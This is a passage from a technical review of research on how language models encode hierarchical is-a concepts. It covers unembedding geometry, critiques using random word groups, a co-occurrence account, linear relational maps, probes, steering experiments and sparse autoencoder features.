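Nava and Wyart's account of how hierarchy arises from word co-occurrence needs no curved space. In their fitted model of a small hierarchy of organisms, the inner product of two words' vectors falls exponentially with the number of links between them:

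inner product = 1.967 × e^(−1.235 × links)

The inner product is 1.97 for a word with itself, 0.57 for a word and its direct hypernym, 0.17 at two links and 0.01 at four. Words a few links apart are therefore almost perpendicular, and the distance between them levels off, rising from 1.67 at one link to 1.90 at two and 1.98 at four. All the vectors have the same length, so length, unlike radius in a Poincaré embedding, cannot show which word is broader.

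These differences can be tested directly in activations. If a model arranges concepts hyperbolically, broad concepts should lie closer to the centre than narrow ones of similar frequency, and the distance between two concepts should keep growing with the number of links between them. If Nava and Wyart's account also holds for activations, vector length should be only weakly related to generality, and distances should level off after a few links.

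## Directions for broad concepts in the output vocabulary

A language model uses unembedding vectors to score possible next tokens. They are a convenient place to look for a direction that represents a broad concept, because each vector belongs to a single token and doesn't change with the text. Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) developed a theory of how such directions should be arranged if the concepts form a hierarchy, and tested it on more than 900 WordNet concepts in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*. Critics found part of the same pattern in random groups of words, and Nava and Wyart later showed that much of the rest can come from word co-occurrence alone.

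### A concept without an opposite

"King" and "queen" differ mainly in gender, as do "man" and "woman", so a researcher can find a gender direction by subtracting one word's vector from the other's in each pair. This doesn't work for "is an animal", because no word differs from "sparrow" only in not being an animal.

Park and colleagues instead defined a concept's direction by what happens when a researcher steers with it. Let g(y) be the unembedding vector of the word y. Adding a vector v to the last activation changes the log odds of y over another word z by

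v · (g(y) − g(z))

whatever the text was. A vector for "animal" should raise the odds of every animal word over every other word. It should not change the odds of "dog" over "cat", or of birds over mammals, because it would then represent a mixture of "animal" and something narrower. Nor should it affect anything that can vary independently of "animal", such as whether the text is in English or French.

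Therefore, v must have the same inner product with every animal word and a single lower one with every other word. Moving the origin of the space makes the lower value zero. In this ideal case, a penguin is as much a bird as a robin is, so the theory excludes differences in typicality. Park and colleagues expect real models to come close to this, with the inner products scattered narrowly around the two values.

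These values also give the vector a length. If v is only a direction, 2v is just as good, and it makes no sense to subtract "animal" from "bird". Park and colleagues therefore scaled v so that

v · g(y) = |v|² for animal words, and 0 for all others

where |v| is the length of v. Subtraction then has a meaning. Adding "bird" minus "mammal" to an activation, for example, shifts the odds from mammals to birds.

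### Whitening and estimation

The model's behaviour does not determine the angle between two unembedding vectors. If we stretched all of them along one axis and shrank the activations to compensate, every probability would stay the same but the angles would change. Whether two concept vectors are perpendicular therefore depends on which version of the space a researcher uses. Park and colleagues wanted one in which concepts that can vary independently are perpendicular, and they approximated it by whitening the vectors:

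g(y) = Cov(γ)^(−1/2) × (γ(y) − average of γ)

Here γ(y) is the original unembedding vector, and Cov(γ) is the covariance of these vectors across the vocabulary. Whitening makes the vectors vary equally in every direction. Suppose they have a mean of zero, and their horizontal and vertical coordinates are uncorrelated, with standard deviations of 10 and 1. Whitening turns (10, 1) and (10, −1), which have a cosine of 0.98, into (1, 1) and (1, −1), which are perpendicular.

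To estimate the vector for "bird", Park and colleagues listed all the words under "bird" in WordNet, along with their plural and capitalised forms. If m is the average of these words' whitened vectors and C is their covariance, the estimate is

v = (u · m) u, where u is C⁻¹m scaled to length 1

Multiplying by C⁻¹ gives less weight to directions in which the vectors for bird words differ from one another. The plain average m also works as an estimate, but Park and colleagues found that the words' inner products with it varied more. The resulting concept vector differs from the unembedding vector of "bird", which is only one word on the list.

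### Parents, children and siblings

Since the "animal" vector should not change the odds of birds over other animals, it should be perpendicular to the vector that separates them:

animal · (bird − animal) = 0

"Bird" is then "animal" plus a perpendicular refinement. As an example, take a vocabulary of six words whose vectors all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other. The average of a concept's words then meets all the requirements:

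| | dog | cat | sparrow | owl | oak | rose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| animal | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |
| bird | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| bird − animal | −1/4 | −1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

The inner product of the top and bottom rows is −1/16 − 1/16 + 1/16 + 1/16 = 0, so the two vectors are orthogonal. By Pythagoras's theorem, the narrower concept must then have the longer vector. The squared length of "bird" is 1/2, the sum of 1/4 for "animal" and 1/4 for the difference.

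Park and colleagues also proved that mutually exclusive concepts form a simplex (a triangle for three concepts, a tetrahedron for four) if the model can change their probabilities freely. If "mammal", "bird" and "fish" lay on a single line, moving along it could not make fish more likely without also changing the odds of birds over mammals. The theory also requires the triangle formed by these three concepts to be perpendicular to the "animal" vector.

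### Tests on WordNet

Park and colleagues tested the theory on every WordNet concept with at least 50 words in the vocabulary of Gemma 2B, which gave 593 noun and 364 verb concepts. They repeated the noun tests on LLaMA-3 8B and got largely the same results.

Park and colleagues first estimated each concept's vector from 70% of the concept's words. They then took the inner product of that vector with the unembedding vector of each remaining word and divided it by the concept vector's squared length. The theory predicts a result of 1 for members of the concept and 0 for other words. For most concepts, the held-out members were near 1 and random words were near 0. When the researchers shuffled the unembedding vectors among the words, the held-out members also fell to about 0.

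This is good evidence that the words for a broad concept share a direction, but the test was fairly easy. "Sparrow" could be in the training set and "Sparrows" in the test set. The comparison words were random, so the test cannot show whether the "bird" vector distinguishes birds from bats and butterflies.

For the steering test, Park and colleagues calculated how much a vector that separates two broad concepts changes the log odds between their words, and between the words of two narrower concepts that should not be affected:

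| Steering vector | Change for its own words | Narrower pair | Change for the narrower pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| plant to animal | 5.13 ± 1.17 | mammal to reptile | −0.06 ± 1.22 |
| fluid to solid | 9.83 ± 1.11 | crystal to food | 0.38 ± 1.54 |
| scientist to contestant | 14.42 ± 0.95 | athlete to player | −0.15 ± 1.14 |

The number after each ± is the standard deviation across pairs of words. On average, steering from "plant" to "animal" multiplies the odds of an animal word over a plant word by about 170. The average effect on mammals and reptiles is close to zero, but a standard deviation of 1.22 means the odds between a particular mammal and a particular reptile often change by a factor of three or more. These changes were calculated for the model's last step, using vectors estimated on all the words, so they do not show what happens when a researcher steers an earlier layer.

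The cosine between the parent vector and the child-minus-parent vector was close to zero across the hierarchy, as predicted, but only with whitening. *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures* (2025) also reports that an SAE trained on unembedding vectors found no meaningful features unless the vectors were whitened first.

The theory applies only to the last layer, as Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) adds that the method needs concepts whose members are single tokens, so it cannot represent the fact that Babe Ruth was a baseball player. The vectors also concern the next word, so a "deception" vector estimated this way would make words such as "fraud" and "lie" more likely, which is different from detecting that the model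 is deceiving someone.

### Random groups and opposite emotions

The 2024 blog post *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models* applied Park and colleagues' code to groups of words that should not have this geometry. Some groups were random: one included "toaster", "penguin" and "jelly", and another included "sandwich", "yo-yo" and "plank". Others were emotions, such as joy ("bliss", "mirth") and sadness ("anguish", "melancholy"). The random groups showed the same perpendicular pattern and also formed simplices. Words for joy had inner products near zero with the "sadness" vector, although one might expect negative values for opposites.

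In *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models*, Golechha, Bushnaq and colleagues extended the argument and found the same geometry in random, untrained unembedding vectors. They attribute it to whitening and the number of dimensions. The cosine between two random vectors in n dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√n. Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors have 2,048 dimensions, so the standard deviation is only 0.022, and almost any two unrelated vectors are nearly perpendicular. Whitening strengthens the effect by removing directions that many words share.

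If the word vectors are perpendicular, a made-up hierarchy satisfies the theory as well as a real one. In the six-word example, the calculation would be the same if "sandwich" and "running" replaced "sparrow" and "owl". *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes this point with the letters a to f and invented categories such as "blegg". Its example adds the word vectors instead of averaging them, so the parent's inner product with the difference is −2 rather than 0. The argument still holds with Park and colleagues' scaling.

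Simplices are even easier to get. Three points form a triangle unless they lie exactly on a line, and a few random points in 2,048 dimensions will practically always form a simplex. A reader who repeated the test with random tokens from Gemma's vocabulary did find smaller simplices than the one for animals. This is expected, because averaging mostly cancels out unrelated vectors but preserves whatever the words share.

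The example of joy and sadness is weaker. The theory predicts an inner product of zero between the "sadness" vector and every word that isn't a sad word, including "bliss". Park also noted in a comment on the blog post that the plot did not use a vector for joy. When one was estimated from the post's word lists, its cosine with the sadness vector was 0.22. A small positive value is reasonable, since joy and sadness are both emotions and their words have that in common. Golechha and colleagues object that such vectors make it impossible to steer in both directions. Subtracting "sadness" would indeed not favour joyful words over neutral ones, but a researcher can steer from sadness to joy by adding "joy" minus "sadness".

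### Which controls answer the objection

Park accepted that the original experiments lacked sufficient baselines, and the published version has several. Most of them compare the real unembedding vectors with shuffled ones, which turn every concept into a random group of words but keep the lists nested, so that the words for "bird" are still among the words for "animal":

| Test | Real vectors | Shuffled vectors |
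|---|---|---|
| Held-out words of a concept (theory: 1) | near 1 | near 0 |
| Cosine of siblings, such as "bird" and "mammal" | positive | near 0 |
| Cosine of parent with child minus parent, all words | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same, with separate samples of 70% of the words | near 0 | about −0.2 |

The held-out words and sibling concepts show that at least some of these results depend on meaning. A random group of words has no direction that extends to words outside the sample, and two random groups are no more similar than any other two.

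When Park and colleagues used all the words, however, shuffled vectors were just as perpendicular as real ones. They explain this by the nesting. Suppose that "animal" has N words, that "bird" has n of them, and that the word vectors are perpendicular and have squared length d. The average for "bird" and the average for "animal" share n words, so their inner product is

n × (1/n) × (1/N) × d = d/N

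The squared length of the "animal" average is also d/N. Subtracting one from the other gives zero, whatever the words mean.

To break the nesting, Park and colleagues drew a separate 70% sample for every concept. The inner product is still d/N on average, but the squared length of "animal" rises to d/(0.7N) because it is now an average of fewer words. If the parent has two to four times as many words as the child, the cosine for shuffled vectors should therefore be between −0.16 and −0.24, which matches the result of about −0.2. For real vectors, the cosine stays near zero because words in a real category have something in common, so averages from different samples are nearly the same. This control shows an effect of meaning, but mostly the one that the held-out words had already shown.

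Park and colleagues also replaced each parent with a random concept, and the cosine moved far from zero. They took this as evidence that the result isn't just a property of high-dimensional space. Lee and colleagues explain why it proves little. If r is the random parent and c the child, c · r is close to zero, so

r · (c − r) ≈ −|r|²

which is negative simply because r has a length. If both vectors are equally long, the cosine is about −0.71. Any collection of unrelated vectors would give this result.

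Averaging gives another reason to expect values near zero. If each concept vector were the plain average of its words' vectors, and each of a parent's words belonged to exactly one child, the parent would be the average of its children, weighted by their word counts. The inner product of the parent with child minus parent would then have a weighted average of zero across the children, whatever the word vectors were, so only the values for individual children would be informative. In Gemma, most of these are close to zero, so a concept's children seem to contain roughly equal amounts of the parent's vector. Even with the controls, the simplices are not evidence of a hierarchy.

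### From co-occurrence to a tree

Nava and Wyart asked where the remaining structure comes from. They began with a measure of how often two words occur near each other in Wikipedia. If R is the number of times they do so divided by the number expected by chance, the measure is

M = 2(R − 1)/(R + 1)

M ranks pairs in the same order as PMI but always lies between −2 and 2. On average, M fell roughly exponentially as the number of links between two words in WordNet increased. In the fitted curve, words one link apart occur together about 1.8 times as often as by chance, compared with 1.2 times for two links and 1.05 times for three.

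The inner products of word2vec's vectors approximate a table of such values, so the vectors' layout depends on the table's eigenvectors. An eigenvector is a list of numbers, one for each word, that is only rescaled when multiplied by the table. The scaling factor is the eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the word vectors, and the eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues account for most of the vectors' length.

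Take the top of Nava and Wyart's organism tree, where "organism" divides into "plant" and "animal", "plant" into "flower" and "tree", and "animal" into "bird" and "fish". If every entry in the table follows the fitted curve exactly, these are the four leading eigenvectors:

| Eigenvalue | organism | plant | animal | flower | tree | bird | fish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.47 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
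| 2.71 | 0 | 0.45 | −0.45 | 0.39 | 0.39 | −0.39 | −0.39 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 0 |
| 1.80 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

The top eigenvector has the same sign everywhere and varies only with level in the hierarchy. The next one separates plants from animals, and the last two separate flowers from trees and birds from fish. Because these two have equal eigenvalues, any mixture of them is also an eigenvector, so in real data the two splits may appear blended.

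Nava and Wyart proved that this order holds for any regular tree, in which every word above the bottom level has the same number of children, as long as M is positive and falls with distance. The proof relies on symmetry, since swapping the plant and animal branches leaves all distances unchanged. If we give plants positive numbers and animals matching negative ones, then multiply by the table, the two sides cancel at "organism", which is equally far from both. The result is positive at "flower" because the other plants are closer than the animals. Multiplying by the table therefore preserves the division between the branches.

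Broad splits come before fine ones because they involve more levels. The split between birds and fish has a single value, 1.80, which is M for a word with itself minus M for two siblings. The split between plants and animals combines two levels, and its values form a small table:

| | plant/animal level | level below |
|---|---|---|
| plant/animal level | 1.80 | 0.74 |
| level below | 0.74 | 2.11 |

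The fine split's value is in the top left corner, and the largest eigenvalue of such a table is at least as large as every entry on its diagonal. In this example, the largest eigenvalue is 2.71. In a deeper tree, the table for each split contains the table for the split below it, so the same argument applies at every level.

### Tests on subtrees

WordNet is not regular, so Nava and Wyart searched it for regular subtrees. They kept words that were single tokens in Gemma and had a clear main sense, then looked for 15-word trees in which every word has two children down to a depth of three. Twenty-one words, including "organism" and "cognition", could serve as the root, and Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 trees for each root.

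They then compared the k leading eigenvectors that the theory predicts with those computed from the actual vectors. The score is 1 if the two sets span the same space and k/15 on average if they are unrelated. Both word2vec vectors and Gemma 2B's unembedding vectors scored well above a baseline with shuffled words, and above a stricter baseline that kept the same 15 vectors but shuffled their positions in the tree. The pattern was present in Gemma with and without whitening, so it is less sensitive to that choice than Park and colleagues' perpendicular vectors are. With trees of depth two, they could test 144 roots, and most of these also scored above the stricter baseline.

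The word2vec result follows partly from the method, because Nava and Wyart calculated the vectors from the same co-occurrence table they had fitted the curve to, rather than training them. The result does show that the average curve describes individual subtrees reasonably well. The Gemma result is stronger evidence because Gemma learned its vectors by predicting text.

Nava and Wyart then repeated Park and colleagues' test without a language model. They made artificial vectors whose inner products followed the fitted curve, and so depended only on the number of WordNet links between words, and estimated concept vectors from separate 70% samples. The child vector minus the parent vector was again nearly perpendicular to the parent vector. The artificial vectors also passed the test with held-out words, though with more scatter than Gemma's. The held-out result matters more because that test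 was the best answer to the objection based on the random groups.

The geometry can therefore arise without any mechanism for handling hierarchies. A model only has to learn that "sparrow" appears in contexts more like those of "owl" than those of "oak". Gemma may still have such a mechanism, but its unembedding vectors are not evidence for one. A concept vector that separates animal words from other words is still useful, however it arose.

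### Which term is broader

The number of links from "bird" to "animal" is the same as from "animal" to "bird", so a measure based only on this number, like cosine, can't show which word is broader. In the chain "organism", "animal", "bird", neighbouring words are one link apart and the two ends are two links apart, and these distances stay the same when the chain is reversed.

A whole tree contains more information than a chain. The leading eigenvector has large entries for words with many close neighbours, which are not always the broadest words. In the organism example, its largest entry is for "organism" and its smallest are for the four words at the bottom. But if the vocabulary consisted of "organism", "animal", "bird" and ten species of bird, the largest entry would be for "bird".

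Park and colleagues' concept vectors seem to show which of two concepts is broader, since the narrower one has the longer vector, but this difference may come from the number of words used to estimate each vector. The word lists came from WordNet, and the broader concept always had the longer list. The average of n unrelated vectors of equal length has a length proportional to 1/√n, so a list of 50 random words gives a vector about three times as long as a list of 500. Parent and child would therefore usually come out in the right order even if the vectors were shuffled. As with word frequency in the older research, a method can identify the broader term just by measuring how much falls under it.

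To test whether the model itself treats "animal" as the broader concept, a researcher would again have to hold out a whole branch, such as birds. Park and colleagues used random samples instead. If the model does treat "animal" as broader, an "animal" vector estimated without any birds should still give values near 1 for words for birds, while the "bird" vector should give values near 0 for words for mammals.

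## Is-a information in the middle layers

A token's unembedding vector is the same in every text, so it cannot show how a model infers that the sparrow in a particular sentence is a bird. Several studies from 2026 look for this information in activations instead. The most detailed revives the idea from hypernymy research that a linear map can turn a word's vector into its hypernym's vector.

### Projection learning

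As with "king" and "queen", the difference between a hypernym's vector and its hyponym's might be nearly the same for every pair. Fu, Guo and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Semantic Hierarchies via Word Embeddings*, found that it varies. The differences were similar for pairs of animals, but pairs of occupations had different ones. They therefore replaced the fixed difference with a matrix Φ. Given known pairs of a hyponym x and a hypernym y, they chose the Φ that minimises the average of

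‖Φx − y‖²

Projection learning classifies a new pair of words as hypernymy if a learned matrix Φ maps the narrower word's vector x close enough to the broader word's vector y. Fu and colleagues also grouped the training pairs into clusters with similar differences between the two vectors, and fitted a separate matrix for each cluster. The method had an F1 of 0.74 on a hand-labelled set of Chinese words.

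Unlike a linear classifier on word pairs, projection learning can reject mismatched pairs, because the squared distance between Φx and y contains the term y·Φx, which compares the two words. Suppose "sparrow" is at (1, 0), "banana" at (0, 1), "animal" at (2, 0) and "fruit" at (0, 2), and Φ doubles every vector. The squared distance is 0 for (sparrow, animal) and (banana, fruit), and 8 for (sparrow, fruit) and (banana, animal). But training only on true pairs doesn't penalise a matrix that also sends "sparrow" close to "fish".

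### A map taken from the model itself

Linear maps can predict hypernyms in the activations of language models too, as Nava and Wyart note. Fitting one directly would take many example pairs, because an activation in Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 numbers and the matrix would have almost 17 million. In *Identifying Linear Relational Concepts in Large Language Models*, Chanin, Hunter and Camburu (2023) used a technique by Hernandez and colleagues that derives the matrix from the model's computation. In *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues applied this technique to hierarchies, making a separate map for each level of each hierarchy, such as one from cities to countries and another from countries to regions. Each map needed only eight examples.

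Take the prompt "Osaka is part of", which the model should continue with "Japan". Let s be the activation for "Osaka" at layer 12 and o the activation for "Japan" at layer 21. The layers in between compute o from s in a complicated way, but the effect of a small change in s is nearly linear. The Jacobian, J, is the matrix that records this effect. Each entry is the amount by which one number in o changes per unit of change in one number in s. The average of J over the examples is W, and the average of o − Js is a constant vector b. Together they approximate the model's computation:

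o ≈ Ws + b

This map runs from child to parent, but a detector for "part of Japan" has to work on the child's activation. Sakata and colleagues therefore ran the map backwards. An exact inverse would magnify noise. If W multiplies one direction by 2 and another by 0.01, its inverse multiplies them by 0.5 and 100, so an error of 0.1 in the second direction becomes an error of 10. A low-rank inverse, W†, keeps only the directions that W amplifies most, 160 of them for this model, and drops the rest. The concept vector for "Japan" is the average of

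W†(o − b)

over the examples whose parent is Japan, scaled to length 1.

To decode the parent of a new child with activation a, Sakata and colleagues picked the concept vector v with the largest inner product v·a. To test the vectors by steering, they changed the child's activation h to

h + β‖h‖(v(target) − v(original))

where β controls the size of the change. They made this change at every layer, since the model could otherwise read the original parent from the unedited activations. Steering "Paris" from France to Germany counts as a success if "Germany" becomes more probable than "France".

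### Results on five hierarchies

Sakata and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. The first uses the average activation of a parent's children as the concept vector, and the second uses a linear support vector machine (SVM). These are the shares of correct parents and successful interventions for Llama 3.1 8B:

| Domain | Decoding: average | Decoding: SVM | Decoding: map | Steering: average | Steering: SVM | Steering: map |
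|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 |
| Persons | 0.47 | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.10 | 0.32 | 0.65 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.72 | 0.93 | 0.07 | 0.35 | 0.57 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.55 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.57 |

The map did best in every column pair, even though the SVM trained on some of the test data. Sakata and colleagues allowed this because they held out whole branches for testing, and an SVM cannot predict a parent it has never seen. For locations, they derived the maps from Europe, the Americas and Oceania and tested them on Asia and Africa. The vector for "Japan" therefore comes from a map derived without any Asian countries, though the vector still depends on the model's activations for that word.

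Only some of these results are about hypernymy. The location data contain part-of relations, since Osaka is part of Japan but not a kind of Japan. Many of the people and organisations are individuals, such as Babe Ruth and Toyota, rather than classes. The organisms are the clearest case of hypernymy, with 72% for decoding and 57% for steering. Even there, the map placed Cetacea, the order that includes whales, under fish, though it correctly placed dolphins under Cetacea.

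Sakata and colleagues also removed every item whose parent the model could not identify in a multiple-choice question. For Llama 3.1 8B, this left 389 of the 461 organisms at the lowest level and only 1,959 of the 4,464 research topics. The scores therefore describe how the model represents relations it can already identify. The decoder also always picks one of the listed parents, so its accuracy does not measure how often it would wrongly detect one in ordinary text, where usually none of them applies.

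### Why decoding and steering are separate evidence

A direction can identify a concept without having any effect on the model's output. Suppose two numbers in an activation are both 1 for birds and −1 for fish, but later layers use only the first. A probe that reads only the second number will make no errors, but steering with it will do nothing. An SVM would give both numbers equal weight, so a step of length 1 along its direction would change the first number by only 0.71. The Jacobian is zero for the second number, so a direction derived from the Jacobian changes only the first. This probably explains much of why the map steers better than the SVM. For organisms, it succeeded twice as often.

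Decoding accuracy can also improve while steering success stays the same. When Chanin and colleagues took the object's activation in Llama 2 7B from an earlier layer and averaged over all the object's tokens instead of using only the first, decoding accuracy rose from 74% to 81%, but steering success stayed at 78%.

Sakata and colleagues found an even larger gap between the two measures when they compared models on organisms that all four models knew:

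| Model | Decoding | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.75 | 0.53 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.80 | 0.12 |

They suggest that Qwen3 14B may not linearly encode the information that affects its predictions. But an intervention can also fail because the change has the wrong size, or because the model gets the same information from another token. The wording of the prompt also affects whether steering works. With Llama 3.2 3B, steering with the average activation worked for 10% of organisations in a multiple-choice prompt, but for 62% when the prompt asked the model to complete "X is a". A failed intervention is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a concept.

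Successful steering also doesn't prove that a direction detects anything. Adding the unembedding vector of "Germany" to the last activation makes "Germany" more likely after any text, including one about Paris. A direction should count as the model's representation of a concept only if it both detects the concept and steers the output towards it, without changing unrelated outputs or broader terms. The success criterion in these experiments compares only the two parents, so it doesn't measure such side effects.

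### Probes for the relation itself

The maps assign a child to one of several parents. Diera and Scherp instead trained their probes to name the relation between two words in a sentence. They took 1,000 WordNet pairs for each of four relations, plus 1,000 unrelated pairs, and kept the words in the training and test sets separate. These are the accuracies at each model's best layer, where chance is about 20%:

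| Relation | Pythia 70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 0.49 | 0.54 | 0.74 |
| Antonymy | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.98 |
| Hypernymy | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.75 |
| Hyponymy | 0.58 | 0.64 | 0.84 |
| Unrelated | 0.55 | 0.68 | 0.93 |

Part of speech may have helped the probe. About a tenth of the words are adjectives, which have no hypernyms in WordNet, so a probe that detects an adjective can rule out hypernymy and hyponymy.

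Diera and Scherp conclude that information about relations is concentrated in the middle layers, partly because the average layer number, weighted by the probe's accuracy at each layer, fell near the middle of every model. But this weighted average would fall exactly in the middle if accuracy were the same at every layer, and accuracy at the best layer was usually only a few percentage points above the mean across layers. The evidence fits a signal spread over most of the model about as well as one concentrated in the middle.

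Diera and Scherp also tested whether the probes detect the direction of the relation. Swapping the words in a hypernymy pair should change the correct label to hyponymy, and vice versa. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% on swapped hypernymy pairs but from 89% to 65% on swapped hyponymy pairs. The smaller models had similar gaps, and accuracy on unrelated pairs hardly changed. They conclude that models encode hierarchies with a bias towards hypernymy.

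The data could also have caused this difference. A swapped hyponymy pair is a hypernymy pair, so if the two sets contained the same kinds of words, the probe should do about as well on swapped hyponymy pairs as on the original hypernymy pairs. It scored 65% on the swapped pairs and 88% on the originals, so the sets must differ in some other way, perhaps in how general their words are. The paper also labels the pairs inconsistently. Its first example of hypernymy is (dog, animal), but its example in the swapping test is (animal, dog). A cleaner test would train the probe on every pair in both orders.

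For their interventions, Diera and Scherp used sparse autoencoder (SAE) features. They trained a probe on these features and, for Llama 3.1 8B, selected the 256 with the largest weights for each relation, out of 32,768. They then added the selected features to unrelated pairs, or removed them from pairs that had the relation:

| Relation | Increase in pairs given this label after adding features | Pairs that lost the correct label after removing features |
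|---|---|---|
| Synonymy | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| Antonymy | 0.79 | 0.62 |
| Hypernymy | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Hyponymy | 0.75 | 0.41 |

From this they infer that hypernymy is spread over redundant features, so it survives when some are missing, while hyponymy depends on a compact set that is easier to remove. However, the difference between 35% and 41% is small. If the SAE probe was about as accurate as the one on ordinary activations, it lost nearly half of its correct labels for both relations. The probe's margin, the amount by which the correct relation's score exceeds that of its closest competitor, is better evidence for the inference. It fell by 0.18 standardised units for hypernymy and 0.94 for hyponymy.

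These interventions change the probe's output, but Diera and Scherp did not test whether they change the model's own predictions. Removing the features with the largest weights will usually change a linear probe's answer, whether or not the model uses those features. Removing random features had less than a tenth of the effect, but this comparison has the same limitation, because the probe gives most random features smaller weights. The redundancy may therefore be a property of the probe rather than the model.

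Xiong's experiments with attribute directions also test only decoding. With Llama 3.1 8B, attribute directions gave an F1 of 0.77 on is-a pairs for animals, compared with 0.47 for random directions. The scores were lower for events (0.68) and kinds of cognition (0.70), and larger models improved most on these abstract categories. Xiong used embeddings from the last layer, so the results cannot show whether the middle layers contain the same structure.

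### Category labels before a switch

A model can also use categories without being asked about them. In *Signatures of Semantic Search in the Activations of Large Language Models*, Leckie, Todd and Foster (2026) asked five models with 2 to 9 billion parameters to list as many animals as they could. Like people, the models tend to name several animals from one group, such as sea animals, before switching to another.

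Leckie and colleagues looked for the names of these groups in the activations of four of the models, using the Jacobian lens. Like the logit lens, it uses an activation from an earlier layer to score the words in the vocabulary, but it first maps the activation to the form it would have at the last layer. The score for a label such as "water" rose before the model switched to that group, peaked at the switch and then declined. It differed most clearly from the scores for other groups' labels in the middle layers. Those other scores also rose before a switch, though less, and then dropped sharply, which Leckie and colleagues interpret as possible competition between categories.

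To test whether the labels affect which animals the model names, they added a label's vector to the activations at one layer while the model was naming animals from another group. In Gemma 2 9B, the next animal belonged to the target group 45% of the time at the best layer. Without steering, the model switched to any new group 29% of the time. The average vector for words naming the group's members reached 68%, but it worked best near the output, where adding the vectors for "shark" and "whale" may do little more than make those words more likely. Labels worked best in the middle or somewhat later layers of most models, which is better evidence that the models use a broader concept to choose the next word.

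However, the broader concept is often not a hypernym. "Water" is associated with sharks, but a shark is not a kind of water. Other groups consist of pets or African animals. A label might also become active because the model is already preparing to name an associated animal. A stricter test of is-a information would compare a label such as "bird" with equally associated words such as "feather" and "nest".

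### One direction for several kinds

The maps that Sakata and colleagues derived worked on new branches of the same hierarchy but did not transfer fully to other domains. When they used a map from one domain on another, decoding accuracy often stayed fairly high, but steering success dropped sharply, to almost zero for some pairs of domains. The directions in the child's activation that most affect the parent's activation also overlapped less between domains than within them.

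Decoding may transfer because it requires less than steering does. The vector for "Japan" only has to match "Osaka" better than the vectors for other countries do, and a general association between the two words could be enough. Steering has to change the specific directions the model uses for locations.

The method worked best when the inverse kept about 150 to 250 of the 3,072 to 5,120 dimensions in the four models. This range is a property of the map and does not mean that each concept needs that many dimensions. For example, the 33 categories of persons at one level have one vector each, so together they span at most 33 dimensions.

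Sakata and colleagues argue that concepts are arranged similarly within each domain, although the directions differ between domains. They treated each domain's concept vectors as a cloud of points, drew a growing ball around every point, and recorded the sizes at which the balls merged into clusters or formed loops. The average distance between two domains' records was 1.88, compared with 4.87 between a domain's record and that of a set of nouns from ordinary text. But the nouns were represented by raw activations, while the concept vectors had passed through an inverted map, and this processing could make the domains look alike. Concept vectors calculated with shuffled parents would be a better comparison.

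Shifts in activation also vary from word to word under the same prompt. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) recorded activations for about 1,000 words after a neutral phrase and after phrases such as "Thinking of the conceptual category of". If the category phrase moved every word by the same vector, that vector might serve as a general step from a concept to its category. Across the models, layers and phrases they tested, a typical shift was about 38° to 50° from the average direction. Unrelated directions would be about 90° apart, so the shifts have much in common, and Hu and colleagues consider a single steering vector a useful approximation. They did not test whether the shifts lead towards hypernyms.

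These results suggest that a single direction may not work well for every kind of thing a broad concept includes. "Product", for example, includes apples, insurance policies and software. Suppose a model uses a different direction for each of k kinds, all perpendicular to one another. A single direction that combines them equally has a cosine of 1/√k with each, which is 0.71 for two kinds and 0.33 for nine. That weaker signal might still be enough for a detector if there is little noise. But with nine kinds, steering a text about apples with the combined direction would make only a third of the intended change, and the rest of the step would go into directions for other kinds, such as insurance and software.

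Real domains are unlikely to be fully perpendicular, and Sakata and colleagues did not test one concept across several domains, so the loss could be smaller. A researcher can measure the loss by finding a direction for each kind, as Fu and colleagues did with their clusters, and comparing these directions with one trained on all kinds together. If the combined direction detects every kind but steers only some, separate directions are safer for interventions.

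## Broad concepts in sparse autoencoder features

Probes and linear maps find a concept direction from examples that a researcher supplies. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns its features without labels, so a researcher can instead search them for one that already represents "bird". Such a feature often exists, but it may not activate on some birds, because SAE training favours using few features at a time. To identify which features are parents of others, researchers have reinvented one of the inclusion measures from hypernymy research, and their version has the same bias towards frequent items.

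### Searching the dictionary

An SAE computes the coefficient of each feature from an activation h as

a = max(0, e·h + c)

where the encoder vector e and the constant c belong to that feature. Some SAEs then keep only the largest coefficients. Apart from the cut-off at zero, this is the formula of a linear probe, so the encoder vector of a good "bird" feature should resemble the direction of a good "bird" probe.

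In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) used this resemblance to search SAEs for features that detect a token's first letter. They trained a probe for each letter and picked the feature whose encoder vector had the highest cosine with the probe. One or two features usually stood out. They got nearly identical results by training a probe on the SAE's coefficients, with a penalty that pushed most of its weights to zero, and picking the feature with the largest weight. "Starts with S" is a broad concept with many members and unambiguous labels, though it is not an is-a category like "bird".

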